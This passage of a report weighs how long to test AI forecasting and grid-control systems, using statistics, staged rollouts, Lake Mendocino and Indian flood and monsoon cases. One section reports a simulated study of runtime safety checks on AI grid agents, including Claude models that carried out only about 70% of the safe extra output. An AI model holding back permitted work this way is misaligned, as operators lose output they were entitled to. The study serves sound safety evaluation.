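Better records would also help show how much emergency exceptions matter. Nobody can say how often grid companies skip the CIP-010 test, and nobody has used Article 46 for electricity or water. A regulator could publish the number of waivers each year, the reason for each and how long it lasted, without naming the sites. If waivers stayed few and short, much of the worry about emergency exceptions would be misplaced.

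## How much testing is enough, and when does waiting cost more?

The harm done by skipping a test depends on what the test could have found. For rare failures, a few months of clean results prove much less than most people expect. But where there are no flood warnings at all, people go unwarned while testing continues.

### The rule of three

Suppose an AI system gets through a trial of n cases without a failure. Its true failure rate is probably not zero, so the useful question is how high it could plausibly be. If the system fails with probability p each time, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, finds the upper limit by setting that chance at 5%:

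(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. After n independent trials with no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The paper *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, credits it to the statistician Hanley, and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

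An operator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 *demands* (occasions when it has to act). If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

A tool that makes a decision every five minutes reaches 30,000 decisions in 104 days, while a tool that makes one forecast a day needs 82 years to reach 30,000 forecasts. But 104 days is misleadingly short, because the rule applies only to independent trials. If fog causes an error in a solar forecast at 9:00, it will probably still cause one at 9:05. If such errors typically last two hours, each two-hour block counts as roughly one trial, and the operator needs nearly seven years of testing.

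The trials also have to resemble the conditions that matter. If one case in 1,000 occurs in extreme weather, 30,000 trials include only about 30 such cases. Even with no failures in those 30, the failure rate in extreme weather could still be as high as 10%. Flood models are even harder to test, because showing that a model misses fewer than 10% of 100-year floods takes 30 such floods without a miss, or about 3,000 years of records from a single river.

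### What can replace live trials?

In a *hindcast*, researchers run a model on past weather as if the outcome were still unknown. AI weather models take little computing power to run, so researchers can quickly test them on decades of weather. But a model may have been trained on the same years, which can make it look better than it is.

*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind the forecasts that India's agriculture ministry sent to farmers in 2025. The researchers tested it on 2000 to 2024, but both of its AI models had trained on many of those years, so they also tested it on 1965 to 1978. In that earlier period, the system was still better than a forecast based on past monsoon dates and the fact that the rains had not yet come, but by a smaller margin and only up to three weeks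 ahead instead of four. Part of the drop may be due to poorer weather data from before satellites.

Hindcasts also can't test whether forecasts reach people in time. In seven of the 28 areas that received forecasts in 2025, the monsoon rains had already started, by the farming definition the forecasts used, before the first message went out. Five more areas got their only message one to three days after the start. Farmers in those 12 areas got no useful warning, though the forecasting model was not at fault.

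Engineers can simulate as many line failures and storms as they want, but only the kinds they thought to include. When Sandia National Laboratories, a US research institution, tested an AI system that controls voltage, it found that computer simulations can miss the communication problems that appear when software exchanges data with real equipment (*As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady*). After 30,000 simulator runs without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate in that simulator, but the rate on the real grid may be different.

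Pooling results from several sites adds real events, but fewer than it seems. If the sites' results have a correlation of ρ, then:

Effective number of trials = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If forty utilities test the same model in the same storm, and their results have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, the tests provide about as much information as 4.5 independent trials. The utilities would learn more from testing in a few storms in different regions than from adding another forty utilities in the same storm.

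An operator can also count indirect evidence, but give it less weight than live trials. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) discusses how prior knowledge should affect estimates when there have been no failures. For example, a utility might decide that a hindcast is worth a tenth of a live trial, so that 20,000 hindcasts without a failure count as 2,000 trials. The choice of a tenth is a judgement, and a supplier in a hurry will prefer a higher fraction.

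### Five stages, and which ones can go faster

Because no single method is enough, a sensible plan moves through several, giving the AI more influence at each stage.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it misses | Can a crisis shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindcast | Poor accuracy in past extremes | Late or missing live data | Yes, with more computing power |
| Simulation | Bad responses to faults that have never happened | Faults nobody modelled | Mostly, with more computers and test equipment |
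| Shadow mode | Data faults and drift | Operators' reactions, and rare weather | Partly, by pooling sites; it can't bring winter forward |
| Advice | Confusing output and misplaced trust | What happens when nobody approves each action | Partly, if crews practise with deliberate errors |
| Limited action with a tested fallback | Effects on real equipment | Rare combinations of failures | It can start small and early, but the fallback test has to stay |

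The early stages are the easiest to shorten because they mainly need computers and laboratory staff, and an operator can run them side by side in a few weeks. Shadow mode depends on the weather, so an operator that cuts it short should treat the seasons it missed as untested. For instance, a utility that ran a dosing model in shadow mode only in summer could return it to an advisory role for the first winter.

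The fallback test is short and rarely worth skipping. Staff switch off the AI without notice on an ordinary day and check whether the old method still works and whether enough people know how to use it.

Sandia's voltage controller went through a similar sequence. The team tested it in simulation, then with real inverters and batteries connected to a simulated grid, and finally at two sites in Lubbock, Texas. In the field test, the team compared a full day with the controller on to a full day with it off. Voltage at the site typically ran about 5% above normal, and the controller brought it closer to the target. This is reasonable evidence that the controller works in ordinary conditions, although differences in weather and demand between the two days could also have affected the results. Such a short test provides almost no evidence about rare failures.

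### Runtime checks on grid agents

As with a human check, the AI's mistakes do harm only if the runtime check misses them, so a good runtime check reduces the testing an operator needs. If the target is one harmful failure in 10,000 demands and the check misses 3% of the AI's failures, the AI can fail once in 300 demands and still meet the target. Showing this takes about 900 trials without a failure, instead of the 30,000 needed without the check. If the check misses 42%, the number rises to 12,600.

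In *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (November 2026), Xia studied safety checks for AI agents on local electricity networks. Xia simulated a network with 26 solar installations and 1,654 requests to let some of them send out more power. Too much solar power can push the voltage above its legal limit, and Xia chose requests that would bring it close to that limit. The ordinary check used a computer model of the network to calculate the effect of each request. When the model had accurate data, the check approved 3% of the unsafe requests and refused 3% of the safe ones.

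The check did much worse when the utility's records were wrong. A local network has three live wires, called phases, and a common mistake is to list a solar installation under the wrong one. Xia then added independent evidence by having the check read up to four customer meters and run a *probe*, which applied a quarter or half of the requested change and compared the voltage with the prediction.

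| Error in the records | Unsafe requests approved by the ordinary check | Unsafe requests approved with meters and a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Solar installation listed on the wrong wire | 42% | 12% |
| Line's resistance to current recorded as too low | 24% | 10% |
| Inverter's voltage control off but recorded as on | 12% | 3% |
| Voltage regulator's setting misreported | 14% | 1% |

The ordinary check failed because it used the same faulty records as the agent. Wrong-wire errors were the hardest to remove because the meters' labels came from those records. Falsified readings got past the ordinary check more often than any of these mistakes did, and independent meters stopped most of those cases too.

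The check with meters and a probe was safer, but it refused 22% of safe requests when the data was accurate, mostly those very near the limit. It should refuse fewer in ordinary use, where fewer requests are so close to the limit. Giving the ordinary check a wider margin was a worse solution. A margin of 0.5% made it refuse 51% of safe requests, and a margin of 1% made it refuse all of them.

Xia also gave the decisions to three Claude models from Anthropic. Without any enforced check, they chose to read the meters in 89% to 100% of cases. They were also cautious, carrying out only 68% to 76% of the extra output that would have been safe. When Xia offered two of the models the improved check as an optional tool, they used it in 93% and 100% of cases, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Almost all the remaining violations came from requests that the check had wrongly approved.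 For these agents, a better check would have helped more than a stricter rule about using it. A simple program that never chose to check caused 72 violations. The compulsory rule stopped all of them, but it also stopped everything useful the program did.

All of this took place on one simulated network. An operator should measure how much its own check misses before using that figure to justify a shorter trial.

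### Who tests the products?

Few utilities could build a test like Xia's. In 2025 Idaho National Laboratory started Testing for AI Grid Resilience (TAIGR), a programme to test AI products for the grid for the whole industry. In *TAIGR*, Huffman (2025) describes the programme as voluntary and modelled on CyTRICS, the US Department of Energy's programme for finding security weaknesses in industrial control systems. At a two-day workshop, many suppliers acknowledged they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of the AI tools they wanted to sell.

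The workshop led to AMARANTH, a project funded by the Department of Energy on the safety and resilience of grid AI. The laboratory also has a full-scale test grid that runs at up to 138,000 volts, so researchers can let an AI controller make a bad decision on real equipment without cutting off any customers. In August 2025, working groups still had to develop the test methods. Because the programme is voluntary, a supplier with a weak product can decline to take part, unless utilities start asking for the results before they buy.

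For now, a buyer may have little evidence beyond the suppliers' marketing. Idaho National Laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems* compares the AI features of grid control products, but warns that the suppliers' claims "have not been independently tested or verified" by the laboratory.

The Department of Energy has also built test environments at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Mjölnir, announced in April 2026, evaluates AI models for planning and running the grid (U.S. Department of Energy, *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed*, 2026). Stormbreaker followed in July and covers language models and agents. It can make a scenario progressively harder until the model fails (U.S. Department of Energy, *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026). This is a good use of limited testing time, because operators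 who know the point at which a model fails know when to switch it off.

### Lake Mendocino: seven years of live tests

The programme at Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in northern California, is a good example of staged testing under pressure from drought. It relies on National Weather Service forecasts rather than a new AI model, so it is a precedent for the testing method but provides no evidence about the safety of AI.

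Under a manual from the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers had to keep part of a reservoir empty in winter to make room for floods. Operators had to release any water that rose into that space, even if no storm was coming, and in a dry year they could not replace it. The reservoir's supply also became less reliable after 2006, when less water began to arrive from the neighbouring Eel River. *Forecast-informed reservoir operations* let the Corps keep some of the extra water while the forecast is dry and release it before a big storm.

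1. **Studies.** Researchers and water agencies asked whether forecasts were good enough. They published the Lake Mendocino FIRO Steering Committee's *Preliminary viability assessment of Lake Mendocino forecast informed reservoir operations* (2017).
2. **Limited live use.** From the water year that began in October 2018, the Corps approved planned departures from the manual. After the first winter the lake held about 8,000 acre-feet more than it otherwise would have, according to the Petaluma Argus-Courier's *Lake Mendocino gets more water under new dam operating rules*. An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.
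3. **Full assessment.** The committee compared four ways of using forecasts on 16 measures. Its *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (2021) recommended changing the manual.
4. **Permanent rules.** The Corps issued a new manual in October 2025.

The programme's biggest benefit came midway through the tests. In the 2020 water year, when precipitation was 38% of average, it saved about 11,000 acre-feet of water, which raised storage by nearly 20%. The Corps would have saved none of that water if it had waited for the final manual. *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations*, from Sonoma Water, the agency that supplies much of the region, says the water probably kept the reservoir from running dry in October 2021.

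Sonoma Water also reports that the seven years of interim operation did not increase flooding downstream, but a record that short is weak evidence on its own. Even a method that caused a flood in one year out of three would have about a 6% chance of causing none in seven years. The modelling and the limits on what the forecasts can change are better reasons to think the method is safe. According to Russian River Flood Control, a local water district, the new rules allow at most 11,650 acre-feet of water in the space reserved for floods, and the Corps' operators keep full authority over releases.

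The Water Education Foundation describes this testing as a six-year project that cost $50 million. A small utility could not afford that, but operators of other reservoirs can now reuse much of the method.

In the first year under the new manual, operators stored about 20% more water. Better forecasts help operators keep the rain that falls, but they can't end a drought. In November 2026, the lake was more than 7 feet lower than a year earlier, and the Corps closed both boat ramps, according to The Mendocino Voice's *Army Corps closes both Lake Mendocino boat ramps as water drops* (2026).

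### Evidence that early warnings help

Delay does the most harm where people have no warning at all. Fortune (2020) reported on preliminary research by Yale and Google in India, which found that a flood alert doubled the chance that someone would take protective action, and that about 65% of recipients did so. Together, these figures suggest that roughly a third of recipients acted because of the alert.

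A larger experiment in the Indian state of Bihar tests how to deliver the warnings. Jagnani and Pande (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool*, registered a trial covering 319 local councils, each with two to five villages. Google's system sends alerts to Android phones in all of them. In 160 chosen at random, trained volunteers also pass the alerts on by loudspeaker, phone and door-to-door visits. Phone alerts alone would miss many people, since only about one in five respondents in a 2019 survey of flood-affected villages used a smartphone, according to J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*.

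Early results are encouraging. IDinsight's *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025) reports that in 2023, households in areas with volunteers were 83% more likely to get an alert before the water arrived and spent about 36% less on treating illness. The researchers estimate that each dollar spent on the programme would save households $12 to $36 in medical costs in a severe flood season. An earlier summary, J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia*, reports that inland households with volunteers were about 43% more likely to protect themselves before a flood.

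These results show the value of adding volunteers to phone alerts, not the value of the forecasts compared with no warning. They are also provisional. The 2023 survey reached about 79% of the intended households, and if floods drove some of the others away, the results could be too high or too low. Still, people in Bihar appear to have benefited from hearing about Google's forecasts sooner, even though the forecasts have known weaknesses, especially for the largest floods.

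GiveDirectly has planned a trial in Bangladesh that would compare giving families a flood warning with giving them nothing. According to The Xylom, more than 100,000 families would be split into four groups: one would get cash before a flood, one cash afterwards, one only a warning, and one no help.

### The monsoon forecasts of 2025

Indian farmers who plant at the first rain can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows. In 2025 the government sent 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly forecasts of when the monsoon would start in their area. The rollout was quick, but it followed earlier testing. In 2024 the non-profit PxD ran a pilot that sent forecasts to 9.45 million farmers in five states, according to PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes how researchers had also compared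 AI models on the dates that matter for planting.

Aitken and colleagues sensibly required a forecast to be better than what a farmer already knew before it could be released. In one region, the monsoon has usually started by June 26. If it hasn't started by then this year, a forecast based only on historical dates gives a 9% chance that it will start in the next week, but a farmer who can see that the fields are still dry should expect something closer to 42%. A mediocre AI model can look useful when it is compared with the 9% forecast.

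The AI models failed this stricter test for forecasts more than a week ahead. The team then combined two AI models with a statistical model of what farmers would expect, and this combination passed.

In 2025, the monsoon reached mainland India eight days early, then stopped moving north for nearly three weeks, and the forecasts captured the pause, according to the University of Chicago. The forecast probabilities had about 20% less error than those based on historical dates alone. Historical dates were a poor guide in such an unusual year, which makes the forecasts look better by comparison, but the system was about as accurate as in a typical year.

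Better forecasts help only if farmers use them. PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* reports that in earlier research, farmers who learned that the season would be shorter than expected planted less land. Aitken and colleagues argue that one year's harvest is a poor measure of a forecast's value. A farmer who buys drought-tolerant seed may harvest less in a good year and still have made the right choice, just as insurance can be worth buying even if the house doesn't burn down.

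### When to wait

An operator should wait if the harm that more testing would prevent is greater than the benefit lost during the delay:

Wait if: chance of a serious defect × chance the test finds it × harm the defect would cause > benefit per month × months of delay

People deciding how long to test a model can easily overlook how likely the test is to find a defect. If a river floods one year in five, another year in shadow mode, where the model runs without issuing warnings, has at most a 20% chance of revealing that the model misses floods there. If a flood comes that year, residents get no warning from the model. Testing it on more past floods (hindcasting) might reveal the defect in a week.

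In this example with invented numbers, a free flood alert would reach 100,000 households in a district that has no flood warnings. About 30,000 of them would act on it, close to the share that the Yale and Google research suggests. Moving food and livestock saves each of these households $100 if a flood comes and costs it $2 if none does. The river floods one year in five and the alert catches half the floods, so it correctly warns of one flood every ten years on average. It also gives four false alarms in that time.

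The correct alerts are worth $300,000 a year and the false alarms cost $24,000, so a year's delay loses $276,000. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the alert has a defect that would cause three extra false alarms before someone fixed it, and an 80% chance that a year of testing would find it. Testing would then prevent an expected $36,000 of harm, which is less than the delay would lose, so the district should start the alerts now.

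| Change to the example | Benefit lost by waiting a year | Harm that testing prevents | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $276,000 | $36,000 | Start now |
| The extra false alarms make half the households ignore alerts for five years | $276,000 | $174,000 | Start now, but it is closer |
| An existing service already catches 90% of the same floods | $6,000 | $36,000 | Wait |
| Each alert triggers an evacuation that costs $20 per household | $60,000 | $360,000 | Wait |

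The last row assumes that evacuating saves no more than moving food and livestock. If it saved $500 per household, for example because people would otherwise drown, the district should start at once despite the false alarms. An unsure district could send the alert immediately as advice to get ready, and require confirmation from a second source before ordering anyone to leave.

Suppose an automatic controller would save a grid company $2 million a year. There is a 10% chance that it has a serious defect, and another year of testing would have a 60% chance of finding that defect. If the defect remains, there is a 50% chance that it causes a $200 million blackout before anyone notices it. The extra year of testing therefore prevents an expected $6 million of harm and costs $2 million in lost savings, so the company should wait.

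The company can decide whether to wait without knowing that the chance of a defect is exactly 10%. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is better whenever the chance is above about 3%. Engineers who can't agree on a figure may still agree on whether it is above 3%.

A fallback can change whether the company should wait. If a runtime check and a return to the old software would stop 90% of the blackouts, the expected harm falls to $600,000, and the company can start using the controller. If the check relies on the same data as the controller and stops only half of the blackouts, the expected harm is $3 million, and the company should still wait. Taking two weeks to find out which is true would cost about $77,000 in lost savings.

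Reversibility matters for the same reason. If the controller's mistakes only made electricity slightly more expensive, and operators could undo them within an hour, the harm would be small and starting early would be reasonable. The operators of Lake Mendocino can release extra water if the forecast changes in time, but a blackout can cause permanent harm, for example to a patient whose ventilator stops.

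A crisis can raise both the cost of waiting and the expected harm from deploying early. Suppose a heatwave is coming, and the controller could save another $8 million by preventing planned power cuts. Delay would then cost $10 million, more than the original $6 million of expected harm. But if the heat is beyond anything in the controller's training data, a defect that had a 50% chance of causing a blackout might be certain to cause one. The expected harm would then double to $12 million, and waiting would again be better. The company could still use the controller as an adviser during the heatwave, and save part of the $8 million if its operators have time to check each suggestion.
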